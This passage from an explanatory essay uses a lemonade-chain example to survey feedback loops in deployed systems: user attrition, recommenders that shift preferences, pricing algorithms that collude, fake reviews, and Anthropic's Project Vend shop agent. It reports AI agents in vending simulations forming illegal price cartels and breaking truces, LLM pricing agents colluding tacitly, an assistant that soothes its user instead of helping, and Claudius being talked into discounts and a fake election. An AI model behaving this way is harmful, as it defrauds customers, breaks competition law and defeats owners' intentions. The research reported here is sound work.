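The ranking at the stable point can also differ from the ranking by stable signal if the app influences sales of some drinks more than others. Suppose placement contributes 0.5 times the prediction for plain lemonade but 0.9 times for mint. With the same appeal as before, plain settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 sales and mint at 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The basic result also requires the app to keep offering every drink and sales to respond to predictions in a straight line, although Hardt extends it to some curved responses. The stable signal isn't necessarily a measure of quality either, because it includes any weakness for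 sugar that people had before the chain opened.

### When dissatisfied customers leave

The recipe can drift in the same direction even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose 60 customers want 80 g and 40 want 50 g. Each season the chain sets the recipe to the average amount its remaining customers want. A share of each group then leaves, equal to (gap/30)², where the gap is the difference in grams between the recipe and the amount that group wants. No new customers arrive.

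| Season | Customers who want 80 g | Customers who want 50 g | Recipe | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 68.0 g | 14.4 g |
| 2 | 50 | 26 | 69.9 g | 13.4 g |
| 3 | 45 | 14 | 72.7 g | 11.0 g |
| 4 | 42 | 6 | 76.2 g | 6.7 g |
| 5 | 41 | 1 | 79.0 g | 2.0 g |

By the fifth season the recipe is close to 80 g, as it was in the case where tastes changed, but here the chain has lost more than half its customers. Counting customers and asking those who stayed what they used to like would help tell the two cases apart.

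This is the sampling loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) worked out when it becomes unstable. In their model, new users keep arriving, and the share of a group that stays falls as its average loss rises. They simulated a classifier that started out equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from the smaller group.

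A fair starting point can therefore be unstable. If the lemonade customers were split evenly, the recipe would be 65 g and both groups would lose customers at the same rate. But one extra departure from either group would shift the average toward the other group's taste, and each later season would shift it further. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this happens whenever helping one group harms the other enough and users leave quickly enough.

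Their remedy is *distributionally robust optimization*, which gives extra weight to the people the model serves worst instead of minimising the average loss. The operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but does have to state how small a group it wants to protect. In a text-completion task with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, the method raised the satisfaction of minority users and slowed the growth of the disparity.

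To protect the worse-served group, the lemonade chain would have to serve 65 g, halfway between the two tastes. Both groups would then lose a quarter of their members each season, and by the fifth season the chain would have 32 customers instead of 43. The chain would be smaller but would still serve the range of people it was intended for. Selling two recipes would serve both groups better than either policy.

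### When changing customers pays

The lemonade system has so far changed its customers by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a learning system will learn to change its customers because doing so improves its score. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if causing it would improve performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

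Suppose the chain has twenty kiosks, each running its own copy of the system, and each copy adjusts the recipe to raise that day's rating. One copy happens to serve very sweet lemonade. Its ratings are low at first, but its customers get used to the sweetness, and by the end of the month they are the happiest in the chain. Head office then replaces the four worst copies with duplicates of the four best. In doing so, it selects a copy that changed its customers' taste, even though no copy was rewarded for doing that.

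Head office's method is close to *population-based training*, which periodically replaces the weakest 20% of learners with copies of the strongest. Krueger and colleagues tested it on a simple game in which one action loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. A learner rewarded only for the current round should avoid that action, and ordinary learners almost always did. Learners under population-based training often chose it, especially in large populations. The same behavior can also arise without this kind of selection. Q-learning, a standard method, chose the action 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards.

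They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The simulation shows that changing the training method can increase these effects without any change in how performance is measured. It can't show that real news sites affect their readers this way, because the effects were built into it.

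Their remedy, *context swapping*, would move the chain's software copies from kiosk to kiosk, so that if one copy changed its customers' taste, the next copy at that kiosk would benefit instead. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

A system that plans ahead has a more direct incentive to change its customers' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences gradually moved towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Some preferences were easier to satisfy because they made users' choices more predictable. The paper compared a *myopic* recommender, which optimised only for the next choice, with one trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. It scored the items users chose by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences,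 and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but users' earlier selves would have placed almost no value on the items it recommended. The myopic recommender also changed people's preferences, though less. The penalised version, which was trained to do well on all three measures at once, had about 30% less engagement than the long-term recommender, a loss that would matter to a commercial owner.

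The team chose a setting in which shifting users' preferences would benefit the system, and took its model of preference change from economic theory. The penalty still worked when the system had to learn from simulated clicks how preferences change, without seeing the preferences themselves. But the system still needed the rule that links users' preferences to their choices, and no company knows that rule for certain.

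### Is an induced taste a harm?

If customers now want 80 g and get 80 g, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. According to Fybish and Susnjak, some researchers on performative prediction treat a model's influence as potentially beneficial, while others try to counteract it. For preferences, the disagreement is largely about whose judgement counts when the influence has changed a person's views.

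*Later preferences* have the advantage of belonging to the people actually drinking the lemonade. An owner who tells satisfied customers that they only think they like it is being condescending. The objection is that this standard lets the system influence the people who judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, so Alice ends up eating badly but truly content.

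Adding up satisfaction as it occurs doesn't avoid the problem. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He values the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Over any period longer than two steps, converting him gives the highest total. Yet piano lessons could have the same numbers, for a child who hates the first one and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse people's judgement even when the mathematics is the same, so the numbers may not be enough to show whether the influence was legitimate.

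*Earlier preferences* formed before the influence in dispute, so a system judged by them can't gain approval by changing what people want. By that standard it should leave Bob alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, by the same standard it should keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The standard would also count against a chain that got its customers used to less sugar, even if they had come to thank it for that. And people can be wrong about what they will like. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that followed his earlier preferences would push him into it.

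The third standard is the set of *preferences people would have formed without the influence*. Under this standard, tastes may change, and only the system's part in the change is a problem. But nobody can observe these preferences. For their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have based the standard on people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. They substituted random recommendations, but those influence people too. They also acknowledge that the standard will penalise some harmless changes. Lemonade has no neutral recipe either, because customers who never visited the kiosks would have drunk something else, perhaps cola, which would also have shaped their taste.

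Combining standards doesn't seem to solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight formal definitions of acting in a person's interest while that person's preferences change. They find that each one either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations it allows only doing nothing. They are still mildly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory.

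Krueger and colleagues suggest managing the incentive instead of judging the resulting preferences. A system with no incentive to change people's tastes also has no incentive to keep them fixed, so people remain free to change their minds for good reasons. This approach is attractive, but its protection is incomplete because a product can change preferences without planning to, as the myopic recommender did, and as the lemonade chain did when it served the average.

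The owner can tell that an 80 g recipe has drifted without settling this dispute, because the written limit is 70 g. Deciding what to do next is harder. If the chain goes back to 60 g, the amount customers prefer will fall from 80 g to 70 g after a season and stay there, so they will get 10 g less than they want for as long as the recipe stays at 60 g.

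## Pricing programs that react to each other

The lemonade chain has had no competitors until now, so only its customers could respond to its choices. If a rival also uses a pricing program, each program responds to conditions that the other helps create. Both can work exactly as written and still set prices that neither owner intended.

### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist whose lab had wanted to buy a copy, checked the listing every day and worked out the pattern in the prices, which he described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

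Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath's rule kept its price just below its competitor's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a higher price to cover buying a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one.

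Together, the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 each day, a rise of 26.8%. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in about seven weeks. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) gave the peak as $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's fell in turn to $134.97.

Any pair of rules like this will push prices up if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and down towards zero if it is below 1. If each seller had undercut the other by 2%, the price would have halved in about 17 rounds. Neither program learned anything or changed its rule.

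The price drifted further every day from any at which the book would sell, and it kept rising until somebody noticed. The sellers had chosen their pricing rules but had not set a limit that would keep the price from reaching $23 million.

### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Programs that learn their own rules can also push prices up, and one of the simplest learning methods is *Q-learning*. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging each possible price in each situation. After each period, it moves the estimate for the price it just charged part of the way towards the profit it received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate for the new situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.

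*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which such programs competed in a market. In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored only the last price each firm had charged, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

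In this market the *competitive price*, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, 21% above the competitive price. On average, the programs gained 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. That share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

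At 1.78, either firm could win customers by cutting its price. To see why the programs did not, the team forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices gradually climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average.

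High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to find better ones. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which firms' programs restricted output even when they had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Calvano and colleagues' own programs, by contrast, priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or placed little value on future profit. In about half of the main sessions, neither program could have done better against the other's strategy. These results are good evidence that the punishments, not poor learning, kept prices high.

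The more serious objection is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 16 years if they changed prices every ten minutes. Profits started to rise much earlier, and firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But when the team paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered, though not fully, in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

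The market was also much simpler than a real one. Letting a competitor enter and leave at random reduced the profit gain to below 60% and made many price cuts profitable. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same type.

For an owner whose aim is profit, these high prices are adaptation rather than drift, because they serve that aim. This is true even though customers pay more and nobody decided on the prices or the punishments that support them. The same change would be drift for an owner who also wanted to offer low prices.

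### Programs that ignore their rivals

Pricing programs that never look at a rival's price cannot punish the rival for cutting it. According to Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, such programs can still end up charging the monopoly price because their price experiments can become correlated.

Suppose a rival chain opens a stall beside every lemonade kiosk. Each chain now sells 200 − 40*p* + 20*r* bottles a day, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If both consider only $4 and $5, the lemonade chain's daily revenue is as follows.

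| | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain charges $4** | $480 | $560 |
| **Chain charges $5** | $400 | $500 |

Charging $4 earns more than charging $5, whatever the rival charges. If each program tries both prices equally often and independently of the other, it records an average of $520 at $4 and $450 at $5, so it learns to charge $4. But if the two programs always happen to try the same price at the same time, each records $480 at $4 and $500 at $5, so it learns to charge $5.

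The same thing happens when the chains can charge any price. A chain that raises its price by a dollar while the rival's price stays put loses 40 customers. If the rival's price always rises with it, the chain loses only 20, so its program underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price. When the chains experiment with prices independently, both end up at $3.33, the competitive price. If their experiments match perfectly, they end up at $5, the monopoly price. If the rival's price moves half as far on average, they end up at $4.

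The programs that Hansen and colleagues simulated explored prices without randomness, except to break ties. Each charged the price with the highest sum of average past profit and a bonus for rarely tried prices. Two copies of this program will make similar choices if they get similar results. When the results are noisy, the copies get different results by chance, so their prices diverge and are no longer correlated.

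In the simulations, the competitive price was 40 cents and the monopoly price was 80 cents. After two million periods, prices were statistically indistinguishable from 40 cents when profits were very noisy and from 80 cents when they were very clear. The two firms' final prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest simulations and 69% of the clearest. Noise makes a recipe wander, but here it protected customers by keeping the firms' experiments independent. Random exploration had the same effect, and prices stayed competitive at every noise level when the programs instead tried a random price 1% of the time.

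Here, the high prices do come from poor exploration, not coordination. The lemonade chain could raise its daily revenue from $500 to $560 by cutting its price from $5 to $4, and the rival's program would not retaliate, because it ignores the chain's price. The chain could discover this with the random price changes described earlier for a single seller. But if both chains did so, their prices would fall to $3.33 and each would take in $444 a day instead of $500. Hansen and colleagues note that firms may therefore have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified", that is, to keep using a model they know is wrong.

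The lemonade chain's $5 price is not drift either, because it is within the owner's written range and revenue is higher than it would be with better experiments. But an owner who wanted the program to find the chain's best response to its rival could fairly call the price a fault.

Two other papers find prices rising without any punishment. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Explore-then-Exploit Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analyse sellers that experiment first and then use what they learned, but whose demand models leave out rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that simple rules for responding to rivals can raise prices even when firms compete in the ordinary sense. A high price alone therefore does not show how the programs reached it.

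### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether this happens in real markets. The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority, so the team had detailed price records, but no list of which stations had bought the software.

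The team therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists involved, described the method in an article with the same main title. It used four markers:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

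For each marker, the team found the week with the clearest break in a station's behaviour. It counted a station as an adopter if the breaks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software became available.

Adopters might have had higher margins anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. A brand's head office may subsidise software for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager, so the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether each station would. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

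Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins when they adopted the software. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Better demand prediction alone does not seem to explain this pattern, because it should have benefited stations without competitors too.

These percentages depend on the method. Assad and colleagues' 2021 version used three markers, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9%. Where both stations in a two-station market had adopted, the increase was 38%, compared with 28% in an earlier working paper by the same researchers. The 38% increase was 3.2 cents a litre, and prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. In all three versions, margins rose, and it mattered whether every competitor had adopted.

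That version also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. This fits the theory that the programs had to learn, and suggests that real programs can learn faster than those of Calvano and colleagues. But the data end in December 2018, so they cover only about half a year of higher margins for a station that adopted in mid-2017.

After adopting pricing software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishments in models of collusion. It isn't proof, because the team could not see which program each station used, and the stations may have shared a supplier whose program could have coordinated their prices directly. They report no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any brand or supplier.

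A station owner who installed the software to increase profit would probably welcome these results, so they don't count as drift. They don't necessarily conflict with an intention to obey the law either. Clark and Ershov say that most countries' competition laws focus on explicit communication between competitors, so they don't prohibit a firm from independently adopting pricing software, even if prices rise as a result.

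### Language models as price-setters

Language models come already trained, so the objection that learning takes too long largely doesn't apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its firm's long-term profit, with no suggestion of how to do so and no mention that the competitor was a computer. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level.

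Small changes to the instructions clearly affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and brought profits close to those of a monopoly. An owner could easily use either wording without realising that it would affect prices.

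Agents with the first wording also wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this affected prices, the team went back to a point in the simulation and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Everything else at that point was the same, so this is stronger evidence that the reasoning affected prices than a correlation would be.

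In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, with noisy demand, and with two firms using different pricing programs. The markets were still simulated and had few competitors, but several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

Programs can coordinate on things other than price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave language-model agents several products and let them choose how much of each to sell. The agents divided the market, much as two kiosks might if one stopped selling lemonade and the other stopped selling iced tea. Each kiosk could then charge a monopoly price without matching the other's.

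### Price agreements in simulated vending contests

Some competing agents openly agree on prices when they can message each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs simulations in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. In the competitive version, Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

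Later models have not steadily improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that another Anthropic model, Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collude would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten.

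In a contest reported in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. Each agent paid $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its price to $2.14 as soon as the others had agreed. Suppose there are three machines and 300 customers, who all buy from the cheapest machine or split evenly if prices are equal. If every agent keeps to the agreement, each earns 100 × $0.65 = $65, but an agent that undercuts the others by a cent earns 300 × $0.64 = $192. The agreement could not last unless the others punished such cuts, as the Q-learning programs did.

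In the same contest, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but it later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up the products.

The contests put unusual pressure on the agents. A profile titled *Andon Labs* quotes Arena instructions that threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents in tests of an earlier Claude model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents emailed each other under pseudonyms. A real owner could prevent a pricing agent from contacting competitors. Still, the results show that some current models will propose illegal agreements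 when they have the means and a strong incentive. This is a different risk from that of programs reaching high prices without communicating.

For an owner whose aim includes obeying the law, a lasting price agreement is drift, even if it is profitable. Sol's agreement was misconduct but not drift, because it did not last. The lemonade chain's owner could easily miss either kind of agreement. If the pricing agent had emailed the rival chain and agreed on $5, the price would be within the written limits and revenue would be up, so the owner would have to read the emails to find out.

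## Deliberate manipulation of the signal

Two pricing programs can distort each other's data without anyone meaning them to. People can also distort the signal on purpose. At the lemonade kiosks, they might have several motives:

- A syrup supplier wants the chain to keep a recipe that uses its syrup, so it pays people to praise that recipe.
- A rival plants complaints about the chain's best recipe, hoping that the system will drop it.
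- Regular customers want a lower price, so they stop buying for a while or plead poverty.
- Students think it would be funny if the kiosks sold salted lemonade.

None of these people is entitled to decide what the chain sells, so the changes they cause can count as drift. Manipulation is also harder to correct than the bias that comes from customers who respond only when they feel strongly, because manipulators look for another method when the owner blocks the first.

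### When manipulation is worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modelled the problem as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can then change what the Jury sees, but loses points for doing so. The Contestant scores +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so someone facing rejection gains 2 by getting in and will make a change only if it subtracts less than 2. The Jury's score depends on how well it judges people as they were before they changed anything.

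Their example is a school that learns children from homes with many books do better. Suppose the school wants families who own at least 100 books, and a place is worth slightly more to parents than the price of 50 books. If the school requires 100 books, every family with 50 or more will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 150, only families that already own at least 100 will find it worth buying the rest, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted.

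Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal threshold when the cost of a change is the price of what people end up with minus the value of what they had, as with books. For arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, in general, even finding a local optimum is probably intractable.

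Under the higher threshold, families with 100 books must buy 50 more that nobody will read, and the Jury's score leaves out this expense. The model also assumes that acceptance is worth the same to everyone. That is a poor assumption for lemonade ratings, since a supplier might gain $1,000 from a recipe's success while an honest customer gains almost nothing from having a rating counted. A requirement expensive enough to deter the supplier would deter nearly everyone else too.

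To test their method, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer could easily change the number of words, but would lose business by removing a web address or phone number. Their classifier relied more on the features that were harder to change, and it beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumptions about how hard each feature was to change were partly wrong. The team calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing their actual responses.

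Buyers who want a lower price must also weigh what they gain against what they give up. Suppose the chain charges $5 and sells 100 bottles a day, and every fortnight its system adjusts the height of its demand line but keeps the slope fixed. If twenty daily customers stay away for a fortnight, sales fall to 80, the system's estimate of demand falls to 180 − 20*p*, and it cuts the price to $4.50. When they come back, sales rise to 110 and the next update restores the $5 price. Each of them has saved 50 cents a day for a fortnight, or $7, so the boycott was worth it only for those who would give up two weeks of lemonade for less than $7.

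### Fourteen false tens

Suppose forty customers give a batch honest ratings that average 6. The supplier would need to add fourteen false 10s to raise the average by at least a full point, to 7.04, since thirteen would raise it only to 6.98. A rival could lower the average by a full point with only ten false 1s, because 1 is further from 6 than 10 is.

If anyone can use the rating screen at the kiosk, entering fourteen false ratings takes a few minutes. If each rating requires a code from inside a bottle cap, fourteen ratings cost $70 at $5 a bottle, which would deter the students but probably not the supplier.

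Statisticians often deal with suspicious values by using an average that extreme values affect less. One is the *median*, the middle rating. Another is the *trimmed mean*, which drops a fixed share of the ratings from each end, here a fifth, and averages the rest.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 honest | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 40 honest and 4 false tens | 6.4 | 6 | 6.3 |
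| 40 honest and 14 false tens | 7.0 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 40 honest and 23 false tens | 7.5 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 40 honest, nine with a serious complaint | 5.5 | 6 | 5.9 |

The median doesn't move until the tenth false rating, but by the fourteenth it has risen as far as the mean. The trimmed mean does even worse. With fourteen false tens, it drops ten ratings from each end, and the ten lowest are all honest, so most of the remaining ratings come from the happier customers and the supplier. These averages work best against a few values far outside the normal range, but on a scale that ends at 10, a false 10 looks the same as an enthusiastic customer's rating.

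Resistant averages can also hide a real complaint. In the last row of the table, the nine customers who had given the drink a 2, 3 or 4 find it undrinkable and give it a 1. The mean falls by half a point and the trimmed mean by about a tenth. The median stays at 6, because those nine scores are still below it. If the chain had switched to the median to protect itself from the supplier, its system would record the same score for a batch that nine people mildly disliked and one that they couldn't drink.

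### Bought reviews on Amazon

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) is based on watching sellers buy fake reviews, while most research on the subject has to guess which reviews are fake. Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The team found about 23 such groups active on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants in these groups identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews. The team then tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales on Amazon.

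A typical seller asks the reviewer to find the product by searching for it, buy it, wait about ten days and post a five-star review, ideally a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the full price through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Figures from He and colleagues show why this pays. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, and Amazon takes an 8% commission. After the refund, tax and fees, a fake review costs the seller about $19.40. Each extra sale brings in $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the review would take 8.1 sales to pay for itself. At a given price, buying reviews is therefore most profitable for sellers whose products are cheap to make. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment. It also suggests why the team expected few fake complaints. A rival who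 buys a product to criticise it has to pay the full price, and any lost customers may go to a different competitor.

Before the campaigns began, the products' new reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. The average peaked at about 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of reviews per week roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. But many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of the increase in sales.

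To isolate their effect, the team used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who happened to start buying reviews around that time got little benefit from them. Their products moved down Amazon's sales ranking by about 22%, while the other products moved up by about 16%. The comparison group had only 74 products and differed somewhat from the rest, although the team adjusted for the differences. Campaigns that started four weeks before or after the deletion showed no such gap, which makes coincidence less likely.

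The gain in sales did not last after the sellers stopped recruiting, but the products kept their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months. Search position is the self-adjusting part of this market, and it seems to have still reflected the campaign after customers had lost interest.

Sherry He and colleagues found little support for some economists' argument that fake reviews could work like advertising, helping good new products that nobody has tried yet. The share of one-star reviews rose after the fake-review campaigns ended, and for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days it exceeded 20% within two months. Buyers may have left one-star reviews partly to correct an inflated average, but even that suggests they felt misled.

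Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews and seems to have chosen them well. But the median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, while the median campaign lasted only six.

Language models have made it almost free to write a convincing review, but sellers in this market would save little because they still have to give away a product for each review. Machine writing should matter more on sites that accept reviews without a purchase, where clumsy English used to help filters catch fakes. He and colleagues collected their data before fluent chatbots were widely available, so the data can't show how much fake reviewing has grown since.

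### Project Vend

A shopkeeper that takes requests in conversation is even easier to manipulate, because customers can just ask for what they want. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's model, ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. Employees requested products and argued about prices on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nobody retrained the model on the results, so it adjusted to its customers only through what it read and the notes it kept.

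Some of Claudius's adjustments were sensible. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and began taking pre-orders when an employee suggested it. Another employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Orders for other metal objects followed, and Claudius added the objects to its range.

Claudius followed this demand without checking what the metal cost, and often quoted prices below what it had paid. Its sales would have overstated the demand for tungsten, since some customers probably wanted a cube only at a price below cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and then sold them at a loss.

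Customers also talked Claudius into many discount codes, and others cited those discounts to get their own prices reduced. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

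Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. If so, its leniency was a fault from the start rather than drift. But Claude kept issuing discount codes, a lasting move away from profit that Anthropic had not chosen. Employees had good reason to keep asking for discounts, because a message took seconds and a discount saved them several dollars.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

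Under Seymour, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but much of the generosity shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Those cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Seymour also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. An owner who tracked only discounts and free items would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

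Anthropic says that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure, which required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Better tools, firmer instructions and a separate agent for making custom merchandise also helped. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows a profit every week from October 2025, although branded hats sold at a 50% loss.

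Anthropic made several changes at overlapping times, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would make the shop look more robust without making it harder to manipulate.

Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the setups from both phases. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that within days they persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero and to buy a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which it gave away. The business ended more than $1,000 in the red. Reporters looking for a story are unusually determined customers, but a shop open to the public would attract some people who are just as determined.

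Employees also exploited a vote that Claudius held to name its manager. One told Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence, so one message counted as many votes. Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the employee who had proposed it, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to give the job back to Seymour.

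### Andon Market

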